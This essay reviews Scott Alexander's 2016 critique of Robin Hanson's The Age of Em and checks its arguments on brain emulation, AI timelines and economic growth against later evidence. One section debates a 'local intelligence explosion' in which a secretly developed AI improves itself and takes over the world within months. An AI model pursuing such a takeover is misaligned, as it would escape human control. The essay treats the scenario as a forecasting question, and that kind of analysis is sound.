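# Scott Alexander's 2016 review of Robin Hanson's The Age of Em, and how its arguments have fared

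## Hanson's forecast and what Alexander made of it

In *The Age of Em*, published by Oxford University Press in 2016, the American economist Robin Hanson forecasts an economy whose workers are software copies of human brains. On 28 May 2016, a few days before the hardback's official publication date, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander posted a review of about 9,000 words, *Book Review: Age of Em*, on his blog Slate Star Codex. He recommended the book and accepted most of what Hanson said would follow if such copies came before other kinds of advanced artificial intelligence. But he doubted that they would come first, or that the resulting world would keep much that people value.

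Hanson teaches at George Mason University. He has a doctorate in social science and master's degrees in physics and philosophy, and he spent nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA. This background helps explain why his book covers cooling pipes as well as wages. Alexander had read Hanson's blog for years and considered him one of the strongest influences on his thinking. When Hanson offered to debate the book, Alexander declined, mostly because he hates arguing in real time, so they had the exchange in writing. Hanson published an expanded paperback in 2018 and was still presenting the scenario in a 2026 talk for the Foresight Institute.

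### The scenario

Brain emulation means scanning a brain in fine detail and simulating it cell by cell on a computer. The result is an *em*, a software copy of a particular human brain that behaves as the original would. *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) defines an em in terms of hardware, as a computing device built to closely mimic the patterns of signals in one person's brain. A lawyer's em has the lawyer's memories and temperament, and can do the lawyer's job.

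That human inheritance makes the forecast possible. The futures researcher Anders Sandberg, in *Review of Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, pointed out that nobody can say much about a world run by minds designed from scratch, whereas neuroscience and economics put some limits on a world of copied people. Ems still differ from biological people in three ways, which account for most of the strangeness in the book.

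An em has no natural body. It needs no food and never falls ill, and it can live in a virtual world where luxuries cost next to nothing.

It can also run faster or slower than a brain, at a cost roughly proportional to its speed. The typical working em in Hanson's scenario runs at about 1,000 times human speed. Alexander illustrates this with a hypersonic airliner that crosses from New York to Los Angeles in an hour. To an em passenger running at that speed, the flight would last 1,000 hours, or about 42 days. Fast ems therefore stay at home, in a few dense cities, and they have to live close together even to talk. Hanson puts the limit for a comfortable meeting in virtual reality at 15 kilometres. That fits a human reaction time of about a tenth of a second, because in a thousandth of that time light can travel 15 kilometres out and 15 back. An em can also slow down to live on very little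 money. If a year of hardware at normal speed rents for $100, an em with $10 in a bond at 1% earns ten cents a year, enough to run at a thousandth of normal speed indefinitely, experiencing about one week every twenty years.

The last difference is that anyone with spare hardware can copy an em, complete with its training. In Alexander's example, a surgeon em sleeps for one night and is saved in that rested state. A copy starts work at the beginning of each shift, and when it tires it is deleted and replaced with another. Hanson calls these short-lived copies *spurs* and expects them to do most of the work. He thinks ems would regard the end of a spur as something like a forgotten afternoon, and that those who saw it as death would lose out to those who did not.

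In Hanson's scenario, emulation becomes cheap sometime in the next century or so. At that point, human-level AI, meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do without being copied from a brain, is less than halfway to completion. Employers have little reason to copy anyone but the best, so the copies of about 1,000 people earn most of the wages. Alexander imagines a bar in which the customers and the barman are all Elon Musk. The supply of copies pushes pay down towards a subsistence wage, which for an em only just covers the rent of its hardware. The blogger Peter McCluskey wondered in Bayesian Investor's *Book review* whether Hanson meant 1% above subsistence or 50%, and a reply there, evidently from Hanson, guessed 10%. Meanwhile the economy's doubling time, the time it takes to double its output at a steady growth rate, drops from roughly fifteen years to a few weeks.

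Ordinary humans cannot earn wages in this world. Those who own investments get rich anyway, because their holdings grow with the economy, even as their share of the total shrinks. The era lasts a year or two by the calendar, which a typical em experiences as one or two thousand years. Hanson does not try to predict what comes next.

### How sure Hanson is

Hanson assumes that emulation is cheap, then applies standard results from physics, economics and the other social sciences, one topic at a time, until he has a consistent picture. He does not say that this scenario will happen. At each step he picks the option that looks clearly most likely or, if several look about equally likely, the one that is easiest to analyse.

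Hanson expects his analysis to usefully inform at least 30% of future situations if his key assumptions hold, and at least 10% whether or not they do. A future in which emulation never works therefore does not count against the 30% figure. The 10% figure covers every future, including those in which AI arrives first. If the figures are read as probabilities and the book is useless whenever its assumptions fail, dividing 10% by 30% gives a one in three chance that the assumptions hold. The implied chance is lower if the book is also useful in other futures. Sandberg thinks it is, because labour that anyone can copy would transform an economy whether it came from ems or from AI. Both of Hanson's figures are minimums, so one in three is only a rough guide to how likely he thought his premise was.

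Hanson puts the chance of his exact scenario at "much less than one in a thousand". A low estimate is almost unavoidable for such a detailed forecast. Fifty independent details, each 90% likely, have about half a percent chance of all being true, and the book has far more than fifty. Sandberg warns that readers may fall for the conjunction fallacy, because each added detail makes a story more convincing but less probable.

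The details are not independent, either. Hanson's colleague Bryan Caplan argued on Econlib (2016) that they all depend on who gets copied. He expected owners to choose the most robot-like people and treat the copies as slaves, which would make at least 90% of the details wrong. When Hanson asked him to rank the book against what tenured social scientists would have produced, Caplan put it at the 20th percentile for accuracy and the 99th or higher for the number of forecasts.

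Alexander granted that, with numbers like 30% and 10%, Hanson was not openly overconfident, but the level of detail bothered him, such as two pages on how people of the far future might swear. McCluskey was also often tempted to call Hanson overconfident, but he thought Hanson was better than most authors at admitting uncertainty and did not want the caveats repeated on every page.

### The record of long-range forecasts

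Hanson defends forecasting by citing forecasts that proved accurate. The costs of batteries and solar cells fall along a predictable curve as total production grows. A set of about a thousand technology forecasts did better than chance, even those looking 10 to 25 years ahead. Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's *The Year 2000*, from 1967, was right about population and in most of its forecasts about computing and communications. Hanson's colleagues on Xanadu, an early hypertext project, anticipated much of the Web. In 1900, John Watkins described the coming century well.

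Alexander objected that all of these except Watkins looked only 10 to 30 years ahead, that most were simple numerical estimates, and that none portrayed a society. So he checked Watkins's predictions.

The article had appeared in the *Ladies' Home Journal* in 1900, in 28 short entries. Watkins wrote that he had asked leading scientists and scholars to forecast their own fields and had transcribed their answers. Alexander judged only eight of the 28 even somewhat correct. The article wrongly predicted that strawberries would grow as large as apples, that English would drop the letters C, X and Q, and that electric ships would cross to England in two days, skimming the waves and diving under storms.

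His marking is a little harsh. He has Watkins eradicating all animals and insects, but Watkins listed only mosquitoes, house-flies, roaches, rats and mice, wild animals outside menageries, and all but a few horses kept by the rich. Watkins expected cattle and sheep to remain, without horns. Most entries also bundle several claims, so the score depends on how one splits them. The entry on oranges in Philadelphia is wrong about the oranges but right about refrigerated transport bringing summer fruit from the southern hemisphere in winter. *The Saturday Evening Post* (2011), a sister publication of the *Journal*, judged a selection of the predictions more generously. It called the one about trains at 150 miles an hour partly wrong, because such trains exist, "just not in the United States". A lenient marker could probably count a dozen predictions as correct.

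That would still leave more than half of them wrong, and the pattern of errors counts against Hanson more than the total does. Most of Watkins's correct predictions were about equipment, such as colour photographs sent by wire and telephones that reach China. Some of it already existed in a limited form, since he mentions that people were telegraphing photographs over short distances in 1900. He did much worse on how people would live, predicting that Mexico would join the United States, that newspapers would adopt phonetic spelling, and that Americans would look down on anyone who could not walk ten miles. Hanson takes his technology as given and spends most of the book on how people would live, where Watkins was weakest.

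One of the misses does help Hanson's case, though. Watkins reasoned that fast, cheap travel would move Americans out to the suburbs, and it did. He was right about the direction of the change but took it far too far, predicting that building in city blocks would be illegal. Hanson also infers social effects from a technology, and he claims in the book only that forecasters can "dimly foresee" them, as Watkins did with the suburbs.

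Hanson's other examples look weaker when checked. For *The Year 2000*, he cites Richard Albright's assessment as giving scores of 80% for computing and communications and 50% for other technology. Luke Muehlhauser's *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (2016) reports that, in the same assessment, Albright's panel of eight experts judged about 45% of the 100 technology forecasts accurate. That is lower than both of Hanson's figures, so the two must be counting differently. Kahn and Wiener had written that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of those forecasts, and Muehlhauser concluded that they were hugely overconfident. That criticism applies much less to Hanson, whose own estimates are 30% and 10%.

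Members of the team behind the thousand scored forecasts also studied what makes a forecast accurate. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) found that only method and time horizon made a significant difference. Quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. Both findings count against Hanson's forecast, which is mostly qualitative and concerns the next century. The study also found that experts were better at predicting whether something would happen than when. This is somewhat in Hanson's favor, since he says much more about consequences than about dates.

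Perhaps nobody can settle the general question yet. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, written for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2019) examined forecasts made ten or more years ahead and found it hard to learn much from them, partly because so many were too vague to score. He wrote that most of the arguments he had seen on the question were "purely anecdotal", with each author listing a few examples that suited the case. That description fits both Hanson's list and Alexander's reply fairly well.

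### Would competition produce the best institutions?

Alexander had a more specific complaint about how Hanson predicts em institutions. Hanson argues that the em economy would weed out unproductive firms and habits faster than ours does, so ems would end up with more efficient institutions. He suggests they might run firms and cities with the help of prediction markets, where traders bet on an outcome and the price serves as a forecast. They might also allocate space and utilities through combinatorial auctions, in which people bid on bundles of items instead of single ones. Hanson has promoted prediction markets for decades, and Alexander read these chapters as partly a manifesto. He called the assumption that ems would adopt more efficient institutions dangerous in forecasting, because the same reasoning had led Watkins to predict that the alphabet would lose C, X and Q as inefficient.

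The comparison is good but imperfect. An inefficient alphabet can last indefinitely because a writer who gives up the letter C alone gains nothing and confuses everyone, whereas a firm can set up a prediction market without waiting for its rivals. But firms already compete today, and Hanson's decades of advocacy have had, in Alexander's words, "varying levels of success". Hanson's forecast therefore requires competition among ems to be much fiercer than competition now. Copying gives him some reason to expect that, since a firm could duplicate a whole team that worked well, including its habits. But it doesn't show which habits would win, and this is probably where the book's detail goes furthest beyond what its argument supports.

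### What was left in dispute

Alexander still called the book a great introduction to its ideas and found its account of em life coherent throughout. He concluded that Hanson's wish to keep the ems relatable had made the book "fascinating, engaging, and probably wrong".

Hanson was delighted with the review and replied on his blog, Overcoming Bias, in *Alexander on Age of Em*. By his reading, Alexander had accepted nearly every claim within the book's main focus, which is what would happen if cheap ems were the next great social change. They disagreed about how likely that premise is and how valuable the resulting civilisation would be, two "auxiliary topics" on which Hanson claimed less expertise. Alexander expected AI to come before ems and thought Hanson had dismissed the surveys of AI researchers. He also feared an economy that would keep growing after it had stopped serving anyone.

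This account of the dispute is mostly fair, although it omits the doubts about Watkins and about institutions. It also misclassifies one disagreement. Alexander expected employers to drug and edit their ems until little that was human remained. Hanson treated this as a question of value, but it is a prediction about what ems would be like, the subject on which he claimed to be the expert.

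## Whether AI or brain emulation would come first

Hanson expected cheap emulation in about a century, so he needed a reason to think AI would take much longer. He relied mostly on his own survey of researchers he met at conferences and talks.

### Hanson's survey

In 2012 Hanson spoke at a conference on uncertainty in AI, an area he had worked in two decades earlier. In his post *AI Progress Estimate*, he guessed that research on probability had come 5 to 10% of the way to human-level ability in those twenty years, without noticeably speeding up. A few other people there with twenty years in the field roughly agreed. At a constant rate, the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years. Hanson was more cautious in the post, concluding that AI was probably at least a century away and "maybe a great many centuries".

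He went on asking until 2017. He wanted people to judge their field as they had conceived it twenty years before, since researchers looking back can always define a field around whatever went well. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey*, from a group that studies AI forecasts, lists the answers. These are most of them:

| Year | Researcher | Subfield | Progress towards human level in 20 years | Change of pace |
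|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Melanie Mitchell | Analogical reasoning | 5% | None |
| 2012 | Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 10% | None |
| 2013 | Wendy Hall | Computer-assisted training | Under 1% | No answer |
| 2013 | Claire Cardie | Language | 20% | No answer |
| 2013 | Boi Faltings | Constraint satisfaction | Past human level 20 years earlier | No answer |
| 2014 | Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Faster |
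| 2014 | Timothy Meese | Early stages of human vision | 5% | Slower |
| 2015 | Francesca Rossi | Constraint reasoning | 10% | Slower |
| 2015 | David Kelley | Big data analysis | 5% | Faster in the last 2–3 years |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Language | 10% | Faster in the last 5 years |
| 2016 | Jeff Legault | Robotics | 5% | Faster in the last 5 years |
| 2017 | Thore Husfeldt | Explanations people can understand | Under 0.5% | No answer |

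The estimates vary widely. In constraint satisfaction, which means finding values that meet many conditions at once, as in timetabling, computers had overtaken people before the twenty-year period began. At Dollar's estimated rate, robotic grasping would need more than 2,000 years to reach human level. The last column, on acceleration, matters more. Nobody Hanson asked in 2012 or 2013 reported acceleration, but four of the people he asked from 2014 onwards did, and three of those four placed it within the previous five years.

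### The surveys he set aside

In his review on Slate Star Codex, Alexander first complained that Hanson applied a double standard. Hanson knew of published surveys in which hundreds of AI researchers generally expected human-level AI within fifty years, but he preferred his own informal survey. For emulation, he cited a few hopeful futurists and apparently did not ask any neuroscientists.

Hanson had grounds for distrusting the big surveys. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in September 2019, he pointed out that researchers' dates for when most people would lose their jobs were roughly twice as far off as their dates for when computers could do nearly everything. He thinks that people asked about something distant and abstract fall back on simple theories and neglect the messy details, and that someone who has worked on a field's problems for twenty years should have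 a better idea of how much is left.

But AI Impacts also put Hanson's question to machine learning researchers in 2016, asking how far their subfield had come since they joined it. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (HLAI is human-level AI) extrapolates their answers and those of Hanson's fifteen or so experts at a constant rate, counting from 2020. Hanson's experts imply a median of 372 years to HLAI, while the 107 usable answers from 2016 imply 36. The same researchers also said 36 years when asked for a date directly, so the wording of the question doesn't explain the gap.

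Experience explains a good part of it. At Hanson's suggestion, AI Impacts looked separately at people with at least twenty years in their subfield, and their answers imply 142 years. Those with less than ten years imply 24. This helps Hanson somewhat, but only eight people had the full twenty years, and their figure is still well under half of his. The veterans also weren't obviously the better judges. If most of the progress was recent, veterans average it with many slow years, while newcomers have seen only the fast ones and will forecast better if that pace continues. In the 2016 survey, 67% of respondents said that progress was accelerating.

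The lack of neuroscientists is harder to excuse. When another reviewer, Calum Chace, called Hanson's view of AI dogmatic, Hanson replied in *Chace on Age of Em*, a post on Overcoming Bias, that expecting ems first is no more dogmatic than expecting the opposite. That is fair, but it gives no reason to believe the guess of a hundred years.

### Would the pace stay constant?

Alexander also doubted the arithmetic because, even if a field had covered only 5 to 10% of the distance, the future would have a bigger economy, better tools and more AI researchers. Hanson had anticipated this objection in the book, writing that extra research funding usually produces much less than a proportionate increase in progress, and citing a 2011 study by Alston and colleagues. Alexander looked up the study and reported that it related crop productivity to government spending on agricultural research, and did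 not try to generalize beyond crops or government spending. He added that private research spending usually has much larger effects than public spending.

Alexander then overstated his case a little by treating Hanson's claim as if it meant that the amount of research makes no difference. Hanson had claimed only diminishing returns. But progress can still speed up under diminishing returns if spending grows quickly enough, so even this more modest claim doesn't imply a constant pace.

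A hypothetical example shows how much the forecast depends on whether progress accelerates. Suppose a field covers 5% of the distance in twenty years. At a constant rate, the remaining 95% takes another 380 years. Now suppose the pace doubles every decade, including during those first twenty years. The field then covers 1.67% in the first decade and 3.33% in the second. The next four decades would bring 6.67%, 13.33%, 26.67% and 53.33%, slightly more than the remaining 95%, so the field would finish in about 39 more years. Thirty years into that period, it would be barely past halfway, and an experienced researcher could truthfully say that half the work remained, even though it would be finished about nine years later.

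The growth of computing power is another reason to doubt the constant rate. Over the twenty years that Hanson's first respondents assessed, the computing power available to AI researchers grew roughly a thousandfold. If every further 5% needs another thousandfold increase, the remaining nineteen steps would require 10^57 times as much computing power, which physical limits would almost certainly rule out. So to the extent that computing was driving progress, either human-level AI is impossible or the later steps require smaller proportional increases than the early ones. Human brains use far less computing power than that, which favours the second possibility.

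### Building before copying

Alexander's remaining objection, which he thought Hanson himself might have made, was that engineers have always built their own version of a thing before they understood the biological one. They made cars without artificial muscles, the Wright brothers' plane did not flap its wings, and power stations don't use the chemistry that cells use to get energy from food.

Alexander's engineering examples are hand-picked, but they point to a real difficulty. People can copy things they don't understand, but to copy a brain they have to decide which features to include. Brewers who used yeast without understanding it didn't face this problem, because yeast copies itself. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) calls the choice of features a central unresolved question. Nobody knows whether a faithful emulation needs particular proteins,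 the glial cells that surround neurons, or the chemicals that adjust how whole circuits behave. Alexander raised much the same worry about small molecules and glial cells in 2016.

### AI in late 2026

The survey's projections for language have already proved wrong. Cardie's 20% implied another 80 years from 2013, and Kautz's 10% implied another 180 from 2016. By 2026 AI models could converse and translate fluently and turn a written request into a working program. Wiblin (2026) reports in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that they complete software engineering tasks that would take a professional a full day.

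AI video description has changed about as much. The demonstration that most impressed Hanson at the 2012 conference was a system that wrote sentences about simple videos. Human judges rated 26.7% of the sentences as true and only 7.9% as describing something important in the video. Hanson called this "actually pretty impressive", and for 2012 it was. Commercial AI models now routinely describe videos and can also answer questions about them.

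Analogy is harder to score, but mathematical research presumably needs a lot of it. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, found with Anthropic's AI model Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Robotic grasping is probably the subfield on Hanson's list that remains furthest behind.

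AI still fell short of human level overall. In June 2026 Alexander wrote in *My AI Opinions*, on Slate Star Codex's successor blog Astral Codex Ten, that AI was in a sense already smart enough for most knowledge work. He thought it was held back because it got confused, made things up, lacked initiative and often failed to grasp its own situation. He also thought it might need a better way to keep learning on the job than writing notes to itself.

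Hanson has long warned against reading too much into impressive AI demonstrations. In 1983 he read about some new ones, concluded that human-level AI must be near, and left graduate school for Silicon Valley to work on it. He says similar demonstrations have appeared in every decade since 1950. He prefers to look at how much the economy spends on AI compared with human workers, a share he described as very low and slow to rise. This is a sensible test, but its result has started to change. Alexander notes that AI companies' revenue has grown faster than that of personal computer companies at the same stage.

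The survey probably went wrong because of Hanson's view of intelligence. He told AI Impacts in 2019 that he thought it consisted of many tools, none of them fully general. If so, each subfield has to reach human level separately, and it makes sense to ask veterans of each one about its progress. Large language models instead brought rapid advances in many subfields at once, including some whose veterans had reported 5 or 10% progress.

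### Brain emulation in 2025 and 2026

In 2016 Alexander compared AI programs that beat chess grandmasters with emulation researchers who were "still struggling to make a worm that will wriggle". The worm, *C. elegans*, is a millimetre long and has about 300 neurons, and biologists published the first map of their connections in 1986. OpenWorm, the volunteer project whose modest results Alexander cited, has been simulating it since 2011. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, OpenWorm's simulated worm can now crawl, but signals run only from the neurons to the body, and it cannot yet learn or follow a scent. BAAIWorm, a model from 2024, responds to its surroundings and moves in a realistic zigzag.

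The worm's 300 neurons are difficult to emulate even with a known wiring diagram, partly because neurons also release chemicals that act outside their direct connections. Because of these chemicals, when researchers activated neurons in the worm's head and recorded how others responded, across 23,433 pairs, the signals often differed from what the diagram predicted.

The other failure Alexander cited, a $1.3 billion attempt to simulate part of a rat brain, was evidently the European Union's Human Brain Project. It ended in 2023 without producing the simulated human brain that its founder, Henry Markram, had promised.

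Mapping has gone better than simulation. In September 2026 Google and the Janelia research campus published a complete map of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, which Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls the largest brain map to date. It contains over 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. A human brain has about half a million times as many. Researchers have also imaged whole brains of zebrafish larvae, but were still checking the reconstructions in 2025. They had mapped only fragments of mouse and human brains. The largest mouse fragment was a cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the brain, and they had fully checked 104 neurons in a human fragment of similar size.

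Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that mapping a whole mouse brain would cost $200–300 million for imaging and another $7–21 billion for people to correct the computer's tracing. Better AI has since cut the cost of correction so much that Zanichelli and colleagues now put it level with the cost of imaging, at least for small volumes. Emulation is getting closer partly because AI is improving, which makes it harder to see how emulation would arrive while AI is less than halfway to human level.

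Fly simulations have attracted the most attention. A 2024 simulation gave every neuron the same properties and set the strength of each connection by counting synapses, the contact points between neurons. The model was crude, but it correctly predicted some of the circuits involved in feeding and grooming. In March 2026, a company called Eon Systems connected a simulated fly brain to a simulated body, which walked and groomed itself. *The Fly in the Machine* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) points out that this simulated fly could not form memories. After the September map's release, hobbyists posted videos of virtual flies playing computer games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) examined how they worked and concluded that nobody had uploaded a fly. The one playing Beat Saber, a rhythm game, had trained on a single track and made little use of visual input.

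Even realistic movement is little evidence that a brain model is right. *The digital sphinx* (2026), by Tuthill and three colleagues, describes a virtual animal with the wiring of a worm and the body of a fly. The team trained an artificial neural network to translate the worm's motor signals into movements of the fly's legs. The virtual animal walked very much like a fly, even though worms have no legs. The trained network had learned to produce the walking, so the walking didn't show that the model of the worm's brain was accurate.

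Hanson's scenario requires an even higher standard. He told Chace that the em era starts when ems are cheaper than people for most jobs, and that a rough copy won't be good enough. He pointed out that a person on recreational drugs is an excellent emulation of the same person sober but is much less useful at work. An em that can't form memories would be worse, since even a spur that exists for a few hours has to remember what its client said at the start.

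Emulations may also be expensive to run. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 forum post written with help from an AI model, estimates that running one human emulation at normal speed would take 10,000 to 40,000 high-end AI chips. Its author expects human-level AI within twenty years and says that everyone who has thought about it seems to expect emulation later. Hanson is an exception, but AI probably will come first. Money is part of the reason. Companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI, while Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

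### Both men's later dates

Hanson's forecasts have not changed much. In September 2019 he still thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away. In March 2023, after ChatGPT had alarmed many of the people he followed, he wrote on Overcoming Bias that the economy would probably enter a much faster mode of growth "in the next few centuries". He named AI as the most likely cause, perhaps in the form of ems or something more alien.

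Hanson was more specific in *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, written when the language model GPT-3 was making news. He gave a median date of about 2150 for human-level AI, and said he was "pretty sure" it would not come within thirty years and would be happy to bet on that. He also thought emulation only "a bit more likely" than AI based on language models to reach human level first, a much weaker claim than the book's. If emulation takes a century from 2016, his two dates are only about 35 years apart. An error of that size in either date would reverse the order, and he had no survey to support the date for emulation.

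Alexander's dates are much earlier. In June 2026 he gave a 25% chance that AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs would exist by 2027, a 50% chance by 2034 and a 75% chance by 2045. His most likely single scenario had it arriving in 2031. He relied mainly on measurements by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, showing that the length of tasks AI can complete is growing exponentially. He allowed that a shortage of computing power around 2028 might slow progress, or that progress might become harder near the top of the human range. He left some probability for dates after 2045 in case he was "fundamentally wrong about everything".

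The two men were forecasting slightly different things. Hanson was answering a question about machines that match most people in every intellectual domain, a higher bar than doing 90% of knowledge-work jobs. This difference explains some of the gap between 2034 and 2150, but surely not most of it.

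## How fast the economy and the technology would change

Hanson's growth forecast depends on how easily ems can be copied, a trait they share with AI models. In the book, easy copying leads first to very low wages and then to an economy that doubles every month.

### From copying to monthly doubling

Hanson explains the mechanism in a short paper, *Brain emulation economies* (2015). Farmers could raise more children and make more tools, but good land was scarce, so each extra worker added less than the one before. Industrial economies have enough land and can build machines quickly, but they can't produce skilled workers any faster than people grow up and train, so extra machines add less and less.

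In a standard textbook model where machines and buildings account for a third of output, doubling them with the same workforce raises output by only 26%, but doubling the workforce as well doubles output. An em's mind is a computer file, so the em workforce could grow as fast as factories make computers to run it.

Copying also drives wages down. If a job pays much more than the hardware costs to rent, someone can profit by making another copy who will do it for less. Hanson expects almost all wages to fall to within a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities. He thinks this needs only about 1,000 scanned people competing for jobs and 1,000 useful tweaks, which are small edits to an em's mind comparable to the effect of a psychiatric drug.

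In his review on Slate Star Codex, Alexander suggested that growth would be even faster because ems can run at a thousand times human speed. Hanson lists this among his "growth myths", presumably because an em's cost rises with its speed, so the same money buys the same amount of work at any speed.

Once labour can grow along with machinery, the limit on growth is how fast factories can reproduce their own equipment. Hanson estimates that today's factories and machine shops take one to three months to make machines equivalent to their own. He also cites a 3D printer that could print about half its own parts in three days. If the other half took ten times as long, the printer could copy itself in five weeks. He expects innovation to shorten these times, perhaps to a week or a day, but uses a figure of one month for the rest of the book.

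Hanson's other estimate comes from history. In the book's opening chapters, posted online as *Introduction*, he gives doubling times of about 250,000 years for foragers, 1,000 years for farmers and 15 years for industry. Growth became about 250 times faster with farming and another 67 times faster with industry. A further jump of either size would cut the doubling time to between three and twelve weeks. Elsewhere in the book, he says this method gives a week to a month, which is shorter than his round figures imply. He admits relying on "poorly understood empirical regularities taken from only a few data points".

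Doubling every 15 years is growth of about 4.7% a year. Doubling every month would multiply output by 4,096 in a year, while doubling every three months would multiply it by 16. The result after one year therefore varies by a factor of 256, even within Hanson's range for today's factories.

### Caplan's objection

Alexander relayed this forecast without disputing it. Bryan Caplan objected on Econlib, calling monthly doubling Hanson's "single craziest claim". He argued that a real economy has hundreds of bottlenecks. Zoning rules alone might slow it down, and even the friendliest governments regulate technologies that threaten powerful people. Raw materials and good sites run short. If ems are bad at even one crucial task, everything has to wait for humans to do it. Caplan thought ems might add a few percentage points to annual growth, and said he would be amazed if they doubled it.

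Hanson replied in the Overcoming Bias post *Caplan on Age of Em* that someone could have made the same case against the arrival of farming or industry. Obstacles probably delayed both, but people eventually overcame them. He expected regulation to delay the em era too, until some city or nation saw that removing the barriers might let it dominate the world. In a second post there, *Caplan Debate Status*, he added that standard growth models can predict much faster growth once factories can make substitutes for workers. In a third, *My Questions For Bryan*, he answered Caplan's complaint that employers would copy only robot-like people by pointing out that easy copying would push wages down and growth up whatever the ems' personalities.

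Caplan still disagreed. In a rejoinder on Econlib, he wrote that doubling the economy every month would mean overcoming "an accelerating series of bottlenecks". He put the odds at one in a million at most, even if ems arrived, and predicted that at least 95% of economists who study growth empirically would agree with him. He also wrote on Econlib that the world economy would never double in a year.

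The rejoinder shows a weakness in how Hanson uses history. The transition to industry took less than one farming-era doubling time, but that still left several centuries for it to happen. The next transition would have to overcome its obstacles in less than fifteen years, and Hanson expects it to take about five.

A later estimate falls between the two men's. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) assumes that AI can do all mental work and control robots as well as people control their bodies, but that the machines are no better than today's. In 2022 American manufacturers added value equal to about half their physical capital, which suggests that factories could reproduce themselves in about two years. Better management by AI might cut that to one year.

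The research group's second method starts with a humanoid robot that works day and night and could earn back its price in about five months. But the factories that make such robots take a year or two to build, and building them in weeks would cost far more. Allowing for this, the method also gives a doubling time of about a year.

A doubling time of one year is four to twelve times as long as Hanson's estimate, mainly because factories take time to build, which is the sort of bottleneck Caplan had in mind. It would still mean growth about fifteen times faster than today's. Forethought expects the pace to increase as robots get cheaper, perhaps doubling after every three doublings in the number of robots. The doubling time would then fall from one year to less than a month after about five and a half years, provided nothing else ran short. Rats can double their numbers in about six weeks,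 so physics does not seem to rule out such rates. If machines could do every job, Caplan's "never" looks too strong.

### A local intelligence explosion

Alexander disagreed with Hanson about the speed of AI progress. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces the passage that annoyed Alexander, which is about a local intelligence explosion. In Hanson's description, a small team finds a powerful new design for its AI and keeps it secret. The AI uses the design to make further discoveries, becomes better at innovation or theft than the rest of the world combined, and takes over within days to months. Hanson wrote that this looked "suspiciously like a super-villain comic book plot".

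He also gave fifteen reasons to doubt it, including that new overall designs had made only a modest difference in sixty years of AI research, that better algorithms seemed to follow from better hardware, and that most research progress does not come from a few geniuses. He thought humans had overtaken other primates mainly by sharing culture, which would make human evolution a poor precedent for one brilliant mind pulling ahead of everyone else.

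Alexander was a little offended that rapid AI self-improvement was the only idea in the book that Hanson treated so dismissively. Without Hanson's villain, he said, the scenario is just that some group, perhaps Google, builds an AI smart enough to edit its own code, and its intelligence then grows exponentially. He thought this was no weirder than most of civilisation passing from humans to ems in a year or two.

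Alexander is right that speed alone doesn't make a local explosion absurd, at least not for someone who expects monthly doubling. But his comparison is slightly off. Hanson allows about five years for the transition, and the year or two is how long the em era lasts afterwards. Alexander's version also leaves out what Hanson found hardest to believe, that one project could outgrow all the others combined. In the em scenario, thousands of firms grow together, buying from each other and copying each other's improvements.

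Hanson explained this more clearly on Overcoming Bias in March 2023, arguing that the world economy has grown fairly steadily because individual innovations have been tiny relative to it. Humans, farming and industry may each have begun with a single innovation, but those were the three biggest in history, and each time large parts of the world began growing faster together. For one AI venture to overtake everyone else, it would have to keep rivals from using its discovery and manage its own enormous growth, and its AI would need its own plans and goals. Hanson accepted that this was logically possible but thought it "crazy far" from past experience.

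That is close to what Caplan had told him about monthly doubling. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a reply to the 2023 post, questions whether past trends can settle this at all. People who know they underestimate how long projects take should correct for it by looking at past projects, but the reply denies that this makes extrapolation reliable in general. Hanson's argument does have one advantage over Caplan's, because a local explosion needs more things to go right, such as someone keeping a secret, than faster growth across the whole economy does.

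So far AI companies have been small compared with the world economy, as Hanson would expect. Wiblin reports that Anthropic's revenue was running at $47 billion a year in May 2026, about 0.04% of world output. If it kept growing at the same pace, it would match world output in early 2028, but that projection is based on only a few months of growth.

### Growth in 2026

AI models already have the feature that matters most in Hanson's mechanism, because a company that has trained one can run millions of copies in parallel, but growth has stayed ordinary. US output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026 (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). At that rate it would double in about sixteen and a half years, slightly slower than the fifteen Hanson gives for the industrial era. IANS's *US revises third-quarter growth up to 4.3 pc* (2026) puts the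 previous quarter's rate at 2.2%. The first estimate for the third quarter was 3.4%, and part of the upward revision came from revised price data for software. World growth in the mid-2020s has been around 3% a year.

The share of US income that goes to workers has fallen since about 2000, long before today's AI existed. AI may be adding to the decline now, but the decline alone can't show that, since anything that raises profits faster than pay has the same effect. A falling share also wouldn't confirm Hanson's forecast, because he expects the share of income paid as wages to rise in an em economy. Ems earn wages and spend them on hardware. A firm that uses AI pays a software company instead, and most of that money is never paid out as wages.

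Growth has probably stayed ordinary partly because current AI can replace only part of a worker. Wiblin reports a rule of thumb from the evaluation group METR for tasks of the length at which models succeed half the time. Under this rule, models always complete about a third of the tasks, sometimes complete another third, and never complete the rest. Running more copies of an AI helps with the middle third, but a firm still needs people for the tasks it never completes.

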